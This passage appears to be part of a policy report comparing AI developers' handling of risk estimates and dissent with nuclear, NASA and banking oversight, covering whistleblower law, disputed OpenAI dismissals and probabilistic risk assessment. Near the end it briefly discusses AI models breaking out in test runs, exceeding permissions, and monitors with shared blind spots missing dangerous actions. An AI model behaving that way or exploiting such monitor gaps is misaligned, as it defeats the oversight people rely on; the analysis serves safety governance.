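Some answers described broader protection than the company's policy provides. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "full" protection, but noted that its policy specifically covers government agencies. In reply to another question, it acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. The two companies that described their policies' provisions against retaliation both have defined penalties for people who retaliate, but neither selected the options for a documented procedure for investigating complaints or specific remedies such as reinstatement.

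The institute's seven reviewers also graded governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, and the other five a D− or an F. The institute judged Meta's policy reasonable as written but undermined by its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. The grades rest partly on companies' own statements about themselves, and the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

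### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

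Not everyone with a relevant opinion has this protection. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance, some of whom may have no responsibility for safety incidents. The act also covers disagreement with an estimate only indirectly. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could report a dishonest rating. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether a dispute between 1% and 3% involves a "specific and substantial danger".

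Companies have begun to adapt. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing an anonymous process for reporting this kind of danger. The reports will go to an internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who leads the company's AI effort.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent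 danger. Someone who disagrees with a risk estimate would still need to argue that it breaches a legal duty, such as the duty of the most capable models' developers to assess systemic risks.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would help a dissenter only if she could describe the disputed estimate as such a failure.

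### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

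OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI added that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

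Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He received no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

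Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work, and says she could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, and that they coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders.

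Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what information went to whom. It may have legal and ethical reasons for not doing so, as thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, though he is critical of the company. He reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but few of those commentators could have seen the evidence. None of the three researchers is known to have lost their job for disputing a particular risk estimate.

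The dispute does reveal a gap in the rules. OpenAI protects staff who go to regulators, law enforcement or legislators. METR is none of these, and the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. In its post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, but an evaluator investigating an incident may need information that does both. Whether talking to METR is part of a researcher's job or misconduct therefore depends on what the company has authorised, and two of the three apparently misjudged this or were affected by a change in it. Their letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included embedding outside assessors, and was finalising contracts with such assessors.

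Even justified dismissals can discourage dissent. CNBC (2026) quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, so the safest response is to say less to outsiders.

### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

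The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has long had formal procedures for employees who disagree with its technical judgements. Employees can use them without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

The first, non-concurrence, applies before the agency takes a position. Several employees usually have to approve a document, such as an inspection report, before the NRC issues it. An employee who disagrees can refuse and explain why on a form. Her supervisor comments, and the manager responsible for the document replies in writing, then either changes the document or issues it unchanged. The form stays in the record, and the employee can ask the agency to make it public.

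The second procedure, the differing professional opinion, applies once the agency has taken a position. Any NRC employee or contractor can file one. An official checks that the subject is eligible; personal grievances, for example, are not. The head of the relevant office then appoints a panel, normally three people who haven't worked on the issue, including one chosen from names the filer suggests. The panel interviews the filer and writes a report with recommendations. The office head makes a decision and explains it in writing. The filer can appeal it to the agency's top staff official. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome and, if the filer agrees, can publish the case file with sensitive material removed. Its handbook sets time limits for the steps, with a decision intended within months.

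Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. He objected to a 2012 inspection report because he thought newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the reactors should not run until the operator had shown that the equipment would survive. The panel disagreed with him, the office head rejected his opinion in May 2014, and he lost his appeal that September. The NRC let the plant operate throughout the 14-month case. But the public can read both Peck's argument and the agency's answer.

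Other cases have gone better for the dissenter. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns in the early 1990s about cracked tubes in steam generators, which separate a reactor's radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbines. The agency's independent advisory committee reported on his concerns in 2001, about a decade after he raised them, and recommended more work on several of them.

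The NRC has thousands of staff, but they file only a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year. A 2018 internal study of reprisal described employees who believed that raising a differing view had hurt their careers. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment petitioned the agency as private citizens instead of using its internal procedures. The low number of filings alone doesn't show whether staff rarely disagree or have little faith in the process.

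The NRC also has less time to resolve disputes over new reactors now. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for them within 18 months. A dispute as long as Peck's would take up most of that period.

### How NASA handles dissent before a launch

NASA has had good reason to take disputed risk estimates seriously. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The second, Columbia, broke up in 2003 after some engineers had failed to persuade managers to obtain images of the damage to its wing.

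Under NASA's dissenting-opinion process, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They present it together to the next level of management. A manager from the project hears the case with a technical authority, an engineering, safety or medical official whose reporting line and budget are separate from the project's. A dissatisfied dissenter can appeal level by level, up to the head of the agency. NASA normally settles the matter before it acts on the disputed decision, and tells the dissenter the outcome and the reasons.

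Writing the document together forces the two sides to find out what they disagree about. In the earlier example of 200 attacks on a model's safeguards, one side estimates a failure rate of 0.01 and the other 0.05. Their joint document would record that they agree on the ten successful or partly successful attacks and disagree only on whether partial instructions count as a failure. A senior official who knows nothing about the model could understand that dispute.

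In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank as it had on Columbia's last flight. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to go ahead. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objection in the flight-readiness documents before the launch but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither man lost his job for objecting. Discovery flew safely in July, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would usually land safely too.

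### A channel for disputed risk estimates

An AI developer could borrow from both agencies, but it should ask staff for their estimates rather than wait for them to come forward. Suppose ten employees think an official estimate is much too low, and each has a 10% chance of filing an objection. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody files is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the company instead asks all ten, and each has an 80% chance of answering candidly, the chance of hearing no objection is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Fear would make their decisions less independent, so the real chance would be higher, but asking everyone is still far more informative than counting complaints.

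The company should publish dissenting estimates along with the official one. It could report, for example, that 14 of 16 assessors gave a model less than a 5% chance of meeting a threshold, while two gave it a 40% chance because they had seen it finish a week-long project. The dissenters' reasons matter more than their number, because another team can check whether the project was as hard as the two assessors thought.

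A panel should examine a dissent if accepting it would change the safeguards or the published rating. At Anthropic, every employee ultimately reports to the chief executive, who makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to appoint the panel. The dissenters could choose one member, as at the NRC. The panel should also be able to run new tests, because if it could only reread the original write-up, it would probably repeat the write-up's mistakes.

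The panel would have to decide before the launch, so it could not follow the NRC's timetable. Ten working days might be enough if the company collected estimates while testing was still under way. If the panel ran late, the launch would wait. One stubborn employee could then delay a launch, so the company could limit each model to a single hearing on all objections and reopen it only for new evidence.

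Finally, the outside reviewer should receive the original estimates, the reasons and the panel's answer, and should be able to question the dissenters. Staff would need advance written permission stating what they may discuss and with whom. The company can protect its secrets by binding the reviewer to confidentiality. Such a rule at OpenAI would have made it much clearer whether Korbak and Balesni had done anything wrong in their dealings with METR.

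Anonymity is harder to provide, because colleagues in a group of 16 may recognise a dissenter from her reasons alone. The panel could keep the names confidential and publish only a summary, but the dissenters would have to trust the panel.

In Anthropic's February survey on Opus 4.6, five respondents first gave unfavourable answers, and none of them is known to have filed an objection. A channel that relied on complaints would therefore probably have had nothing to consider. If unfavourable answers had gone to a panel automatically, the company would have kept the five original answers and their reasons. Someone other than the evaluation team would have contacted those respondents, and also some of the eleven who had answered "unlikely", to look for mistakes in the other direction.

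Most of the five would probably have withdrawn their answers. The record would then have included up to four withdrawn answers, each with an explanation, and one respondent who never directly answered the question. Anthropic could not have reported "0 of 16" without contradicting that record. METR could have read it at the start of its review, instead of learning about the unanswered question through correspondence.

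The launch would probably have gone ahead on schedule, because Anthropic had already promised a written argument about misaligned models, and crossing the threshold would have required little else.

Even this procedure would have missed an employee who put the chance at 45%, because the survey would have recorded her answer as "unlikely". It would have caught her concern only if employees had to give a numerical estimate on the form.

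## Nuclear plant operators' risk models under regulator review

Engineers who assess the risk of a US nuclear plant have to estimate how likely each failure they consider is, including mistakes by operators. They work for the company licensed to operate the plant or for one of its contractors. The company benefits from a low risk estimate because it can use it to ask the regulator, the NRC, for permission to test equipment less often or postpone a repair. The NRC still uses these estimates, alongside other evidence, because people outside the company can check each part of them.

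### How a licensee builds the estimate

Engineers call a nuclear plant's risk model a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. They begin with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event, they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Some paths through the tree end with a damaged reactor core. For each of these paths, the engineers multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along the path. They add up the results for all such paths and all initiating events to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

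To estimate the probability that a system fails, nuclear plant companies draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. They take equipment failure rates from the records of their own plant and similar ones. They estimate the probability of human error from how much time staff would have, how well they have practised and how clear their instruments are.

David Lochbaum is a nuclear engineer who spent years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation. His *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2017) describes a simple event tree for a broken pipe that drains cooling water from the reactor. After the reactor shuts down, at least one of two emergency pumps has to replace the lost water, and then something has to keep removing heat.

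Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a pipe breaks 0.003 times a year. The fault tree for one of the two pumps lists a motor that doesn't start (0.004), a stuck valve (0.003), a missing power supply (0.003) and a pump that is out for maintenance (0.01), which add up to about 0.02. If the pumps failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.02², or 0.0004. But the same crew maintains both pumps, and one bad batch of parts could disable them both. If 5% of one pump's failures also take out the other, that adds 0.001, for a total of about 0.0014. Operators also have to switch the pumps to a new source of water to keep removing heat. They fail to do this with probability 0.005, and the equipment fails with probability 0.001.

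| Path to core damage | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.003 × 0.0014 | 0.0000042 |
| A pump works, but heat removal fails | 0.003 × 0.006 | 0.000018 |
| Total | | 0.000022 |

That is one accident in about 45,000 years. If the analyst puts the probability of operator error at 0.0005 instead of 0.005 and ignores shared causes of pump failure, the total falls to 0.0000057, or one accident in about 175,000 years, although nothing at the plant has changed. An analyst with a stake in the result therefore has as much room to shift it as in the earlier example with *p*, but here a reviewer can see both choices and ask for the evidence behind them.

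### Checking the inputs

The total core damage frequency is too low to confirm from operating experience. Showing with 95% confidence that core damage happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The roughly 95 US reactors would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate that many. A core damage frequency is therefore no easier to test directly than an AI developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

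The inputs are easier to check. Plants test their emergency pumps and valves regularly, and a few thousand tests across the industry are enough to show whether a failure probability of 0.02 is about right. The NRC has compared licensees' estimates with the plants' performance and found some too high and some too low, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, a 2000 letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. If self-interest had driven the estimates, most of them should have been too low. But the committee didn't say how many were, and it was defending methods that the agency it advises had adopted.

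Equipment that seldom has to work is harder to check. Boiling-water reactors have a standby system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid to stop the chain reaction if the control rods fail. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) found that the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had put the probability of this system failing at 1 in 16,666. In January 1998 the same owner reported that both of the system's pumps were inoperable at one of its reactors. The owner of another plant had reported the same problem in December 1996. In August 1998 workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant found a severed pipe that had disabled the plant's standby system for 13 to 18 years.

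Even if US boiling-water reactors had by then run for a combined 1,000 reactor-years, 13 years without a working system at one plant would be 1.3% of that time, more than 200 times the figure for Susquehanna. The severed pipe shows how an estimate can go wrong when it rests on tests that don't exercise the whole system. However, neglect at one plant doesn't prove that another plant's estimate is wrong, and a pump that the rules class as inoperable may still work.

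### Before there was a standard

In 1988 the NRC asked every licensee to look for weaknesses in its plant that could lead to a severe accident. All of them chose to do a PRA for these Individual Plant Examinations, but they had no common standard to follow. Even their definitions of core damage differed, with some based on the water level in the reactor vessel and others on the temperature or oxidation of the metal tubes that hold the fuel, according to NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*. NRC staff could not accept some submissions at first and had to review revised versions (NRC, 1996).

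Camp, Dingman and colleagues compared the 75 submissions, which covered 108 reactors, in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. Apart from a few outliers, the core damage frequencies of boiling-water reactors fell within a factor of ten of each other. The frequencies for pressurised-water reactors generally varied more within design groups than between them. Camp and colleagues attributed the spread to real differences in design, especially in cooling water and electrical supply, and to differences in modelling assumptions and data.

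Human error was one of the least settled inputs. In many accidents at boiling-water reactors, operators have to lower the pressure in the vessel so that low-pressure pumps can refill it. Licensees' estimates of the probability that operators would fail to do this differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even with the highest and lowest estimates left out. Camp and colleagues could explain much of the variation, since some licensees had modelled harder situations or shorter times. They listed biases of the analysts, and of the plant staff the analysts interviewed, as other possible causes. They also warned that similar estimates from different plants might not be valid, because several licensees might have assumed without checking that their plant was average.

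The lowest estimate came from Susquehanna, whose owner was very confident in the plant's standby system. Camp and colleagues called the estimate an outlier and traced it to the licensee's method.

The effect of an error in this one input depends on the plant. Paths that include the failure to lower the pressure contributed between 1% and 44% of the core damage frequency. If the true probability of that failure is ten times the estimate, the total frequency rises by 9% at a plant where the share is 1% and becomes about five times as high at a plant where the share is 44%.

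In his 2000 report, Lochbaum compared plants that should have had similar risk estimates. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas used the same blueprints, but according to their licensees, flooding in the same room was ten times as likely to lead to core damage at Callaway, and a small pipe break was 20 times as likely. The Tennessee Valley Authority first estimated that core damage would occur once in 3,030 years at its Watts Bar plant, nearly nine times as often as at Watts Bar's sister plant, Sequoyah. It later revised the Watts Bar estimate to once in 12,500 years, which moved the estimated frequency from well above the NRC's benchmark of once in 10,000 years to below it.

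Lochbaum thought the Tennessee Valley Authority had adjusted the calculation until it passed. An innocent explanation is possible, because it is reasonable to check for overcautious assumptions after a bad result. But looking for mistakes only in bad results has the same weakness as Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards rejected most of Lochbaum's report. It argued that sister plants often differ in their supporting systems, procedures and control rooms, and that PRAs should reflect those differences. It conceded that the team doing the analysis also affects the result. "Are there deficient PRAs out there? Yes," the committee wrote, though it doubted that anyone would use them for regulatory decisions. It agreed that the industry needed a quality standard. It also pointed out that Lochbaum had worked from outdated summaries because the licensees'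 updated models weren't public, and said the NRC should correct this.

Even careful analysis leaves a lot of uncertainty. When the NRC studied five plants itself, the middle 90% of its risk estimates for each plant spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

### The standard and peer review

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a PRA standard in 2002, 14 years after the NRC's request to licensees. The NRC has since endorsed a 2009 version that ASME wrote with the American Nuclear Society. The standard lists what an analyst has to do to justify a failure rate for a pump, but doesn't prescribe the rate itself. For example, the analyst has to search systematically for initiating events, account for failures with a shared cause and document the assumptions.

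Engineers from other plants and consulting firms then compare the licensee's PRA with the standard, usually over about a week at the licensee's offices. They write up each shortfall as a finding. The licensee has to resolve it, and a separate team can later confirm that it has. When the licensee applies to the NRC for a change, it has to report any findings still open and explain why they don't affect the application.

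Regulatory Guide 1.200, which the NRC first issued for trial use in 2004, explains how the agency uses this process. If a licensee follows the guide, the NRC does not need to review the basic model in depth. Its reviewers can then concentrate on key assumptions and on areas that the peer reviewers flagged (NRC, 2020). The 2020 revision also gave licensees a way to adopt newly developed methods through peer review, NRC staff told the agency's advisers.

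This saves the regulator a lot of work but makes it depend on the peer reviewers. If they miss a serious flaw in part of the model that nobody considers a key assumption, the NRC probably won't look there. The reviewers don't work for the licensee, but they work in the same industry. An engineer who reviews another plant's PRA may later have her own reviewed by that plant's staff. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, drafts procedures for the reviews and submits them to the NRC for endorsement, as it did for advanced reactors in *Availability of NEI 20-09* (Anderson, 2020). A serious accident at one plant would damage the whole industry, though, so the reviewers have a reason to want their colleagues' estimates to be right.

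### How much added risk the NRC accepts

A licensee with an acceptable PRA can use it to argue for a change to its licence. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, and the NRC will normally consider it. The NRC will consider an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 if the licensee can show that the plant's total frequency is below about one in 10,000. It normally won't accept a larger increase.

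Suppose the licensee in the pipe-break example wants to test its emergency pumps less often, which would raise each pump's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.025. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0014 to about 0.0019, and the core damage frequency rises by 1.4 in a million, which is above the lower limit. If the analyst had ignored shared causes of failure, the increase would have been about 0.7 in a million, which is below that limit.

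The choice of assumptions can therefore determine whether the change falls above or below a limit. But estimating a change avoids some of the uncertainty in the total. If the analyst has underestimated the probability of operator errors in heat removal by a factor of two, the true total is about 70% higher, but the increase from testing the pumps less often is still 1.4 in a million. To estimate the effect of a change, an analyst mainly needs to be right about the parts of the plant it affects.

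Besides the risk calculation, the NRC considers whether the plant would keep several independent barriers against an accident and adequate safety margins. The licensee has to monitor what happens after the change.

NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) explained that licensees decide when to use risk information. They have little reason to use it when it would count against them. Lochbaum's main complaint in 2000 was that PRAs were helping companies cut tests. For example, the NRC had allowed the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. The advisory committee replied that PRAs had earlier led to stricter requirements, including automatic backup feedwater and rules on blackouts, so the later reductions gave a false impression of what PRAs were for. Both accounts can be true, because the NRC imposed the new requirements,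 while licensees proposed the reductions.

### Disputes over a finding

The NRC also uses risk estimates to decide how seriously to treat a licensee's mistakes. It stations inspectors permanently at each plant, with access to the control room and maintenance records. If they find a failing that matters, NRC analysts estimate how much it added to the core damage frequency while it lasted. An increase below one in a million makes the finding green, the least serious colour. An increase up to one in 100,000 makes it white, up to one in 10,000 yellow, and above that red. A white finding or worse brings extra inspections, so a licensee gains if the estimate falls just below the white threshold, and this kind of incentive leads to bunching.

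Suppose an inspector discovers that one of the two emergency pumps has been broken for six months. During that time, only the other pump could have prevented core damage after a pipe break, so the probability of having no working pump was 0.02 instead of 0.0014. The broken pump therefore added about 28 in a million to the risk of core damage, which makes the finding yellow. If the licensee can show that the pump broke only a month before the inspector found it, the added risk falls to 4.7 in a million, and the finding is white. If the licensee can also show that workers would have got the pump running in time in 80% of accidents, the added risk falls to 0.93 in a million, and the finding is green.

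The NRC checks such claims with its own models of every plant, called SPAR (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk) models. They are simpler than the licensees' PRAs and all follow a similar pattern. For years, NRC staff also judged findings using agency tables that drew on insights from the licensee's own PRA, so the regulator's tools haven't always been fully independent of the licensees' models.

Before the NRC makes a final decision on a serious finding, the licensee can challenge the facts and assumptions in writing or at a conference. A panel of four NRC officials votes on the finding's significance, and each can question the analysis. The part of the manual on radiation exposure, which NRC (2026) reissued in August, states that "no credit is given for luck," so a licensee cannot argue that nobody was hurt.

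At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, workers had routinely emptied water from the pipes that feed the emergency cooling pumps, so the pumps could have drawn in air in an emergency. The NRC issued a yellow finding in 2005. According to Lochbaum, the operator's estimate of the added risk was half the NRC's. Such a disagreement is hard to settle from failure records because plants don't normally run emergency pumps on a mixture of air and water. The operator's estimate would have changed the colour only if the NRC's figure was less than twice the lower limit for yellow.

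Lochbaum's group examined ten yellow and red findings since 2000. The licensee's risk estimate was closest to the NRC's for Palo Verde, but on average the licensees' estimates were 12.7% of the NRC's. For the ten most significant events of 1969 to 1979, industry's estimates had averaged 11.8% of the NRC's, so Lochbaum concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed.

However, the older average includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the core melted and both sides put the probability at 100%. For the other nine events, the industry's estimates averaged about 2% of the NRC's, so the gap has narrowed from a factor of about 50 to about eight.

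The selection of cases probably exaggerates the remaining gap. If a licensee persuades the NRC to lower its estimate, the finding may end up white or green and so be left off a list of yellow and red findings. The ten cases are therefore mostly ones in which the NRC's estimate was high and the licensee did not persuade it to lower the estimate. Even so, every difference favored the licensees. If licensees' estimates for lesser findings were also an eighth of the NRC's, licensees would rate as green the findings that the NRC rates as white with estimates of up to eight in a million.

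### When the regulator is wrong

A regulator can underestimate risk, just as a licensee can. In the 1990s, engineers working on Susquehanna, including Lochbaum, warned about the plant's used-fuel pool. The NRC commissioned a PRA whose analysts assumed that workers would begin restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. The engineers pointed out that the plant had no instruments to show workers the temperature. According to Lochbaum, who was a party to the dispute, the NRC kept the assumption, which lowered the estimated risk by a factor of at least 10. As with the file permissions at Anthropic, people who worked with the system knew something that the official analysis left out.

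A more serious failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff feared that parts of the reactor vessel's lid had cracked and prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The licensee wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. Less than two years earlier, the advisory committee had written that programmes to manage ageing were keeping failure rates consistent with those in PRAs.

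The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the licensee's financial losses was a major reason for the delay. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk that the agency generally accepts, but NRC staff still let the plant run.

The May 2025 order that set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors also told the NRC to reorganise and cut staff, though it let the agency add people to license new reactors. The order reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. In June President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

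These measures could speed up reviews that had become needlessly slow. They also give the NRC's leaders a reason to fear displeasing the White House and leave fewer advisers to challenge the staff's reasoning in public. Outsiders would find any loss of quality hard to see, because a PRA that received too little scrutiny looks like any other until something fails.

### What AI developers could copy

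Nuclear engineers have a record of small failures, though hardly any of catastrophes. AI developers, who have no record of catastrophes, could collect the same kind of evidence by counting how often users get past a filter, how often monitoring misses a planted violation and how often a model exceeds its permissions.

Anthropic already has the data for one such number. It found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000, which is no wider than the range in the NRC's study of five plants. But the estimate covers only those tests. Pumps at different plants do much the same job, whereas a model may behave quite differently in a cybersecurity test than when it is managing a customer's files.

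Many failures of AI systems, like errors in a nuclear plant's design, aren't random. In 1999 the NRC's chairman asked Ashok Thadani, its director of research, how PRAs handled design errors. Thadani answered that they didn't. He said a design failure was more like a blunder, because either a plant has the problem or it doesn't. The advisory committee defended PRAs by arguing that few design problems matter, and cited a study in which only about 1% of the violations of plants' design requirements in 1998 had any safety significance.

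AI developers can't make that argument. Users will look for wordings that get past a model's safeguards, and one that succeeds may work on every copy of the model until the developer fixes it. An average failure rate from past attacks can then suddenly stop being a useful estimate.

Shared causes of failure also make it less effective to use one model to monitor another. If a monitor misses 2% of dangerous actions, and a copy of it shares 60% of its blind spots, both miss at least 1.2%. That is 30 times the 0.04% that two independent monitors with the same miss rate would both miss. A developer could measure this overlap now by testing both monitors on the same set of planted violations.

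The speed of AI development is another obstacle. Reactors run for decades, and a licensee can spend years improving the PRA of a plant that hardly changes. NRC rules require companies with the newer combined licences to keep their PRA current and upgrade it periodically until the plant closes. Anthropic, by contrast, released two newer models before it had finished its pilot report on Opus 4. But a developer's account checks, filters, monitoring and emergency procedures change more slowly than its models. It could maintain one risk model of those systems, have outsiders review its structure in advance, and update only the numbers that a new AI model affects. Reviewers could then spend the weeks before a launch on what had changed.

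AI companies could adopt a common standard before they have better data by agreeing on what counts as a successful attack on a safeguard, how many attempts a test requires and how to report partial successes. In the example of 200 attacks on a model's safeguards, this alone would have settled whether the failure rate was 0.01 or 0.05. Without such a standard, two developers' "low" ratings are no more comparable than the core damage frequencies of the early 1990s, when each licensee defined core damage differently.

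Such a standard would be provisional for a long time. Even the NRC is still trialing its guidance on PRAs for reactors that don't use ordinary water. It issued *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* for a two-year trial in March 2022 and reissued it in August 2026, again for trial use, according to Daeryun Law (2026).

Developers could also emphasize added risk, as the NRC does. A developer can't say with much confidence how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, but it may be able to estimate how many more harmful requests would succeed if it removed one filter. It could publish a limit on such increases and add them up over the year, since ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would together add nine in a million. The sum would mean little, though, if a new model changed every user's abilities at once.

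Peer review is harder to transfer to AI developers. Most nuclear plants sell electricity in separate regional markets, so an engineer from one plant can review another's records without learning much that would help her employer compete with it. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their test results can reveal how to build a better model. A reviewer from a rival might also be too harsh, because her employer could benefit from a delayed launch. Developers could still review one another's methods, such as the wording of a staff survey or how a team counts failed safeguards, without sharing their records.

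An outside organisation could build a simple risk model of each developer's safeguards, as the NRC does for plants. It would need the developer's failure rates. The NRC can demand such information, but METR has to ask for it.

The NRC's power to refuse is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. A nuclear licensee that wants to test its pumps less often has to keep to the old schedule until the NRC agrees. No US agency licenses frontier models, so a developer that can't convince its reviewers may launch anyway, and one that exceeds its own limit on added risk can rewrite the limit. Anthropic had already launched Opus 4.6 when METR began its review.

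## Self-reported risk in banking, aircraft certification and pollution audits

Nuclear accidents are so rare that Lochbaum could compare licensees' risk estimates only with the NRC's, not with actual accidents. Banks estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and thousands default every year, so economists can measure how wrong the estimates were and whether the banks with the most to gain were the furthest off.

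### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors do. Regulators require a minimum, and owners generally prefer to hold less, because a bank with less capital earns more on each euro they put in. The first international rules, Basel I, required the same capital per euro lent to nearly any company. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which pay more interest. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and required less capital when the estimate was lower.

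Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. Supervisors had to approve every model first, which took years. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate and others whose requirement did not. The banks reported estimates for both kinds, and Behn and colleagues compared these with the defaults that followed between 2008 and 2012.

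| | Average estimated default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate set the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate made no difference yet | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks' estimates were about a third too low where a high figure cost them money, and about a fifth too high where it didn't.

The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that had loans of both kinds from different banks in the same year. For the same company, the estimated chance of default was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. Some of that gap may exist because the other estimates were too cautious.

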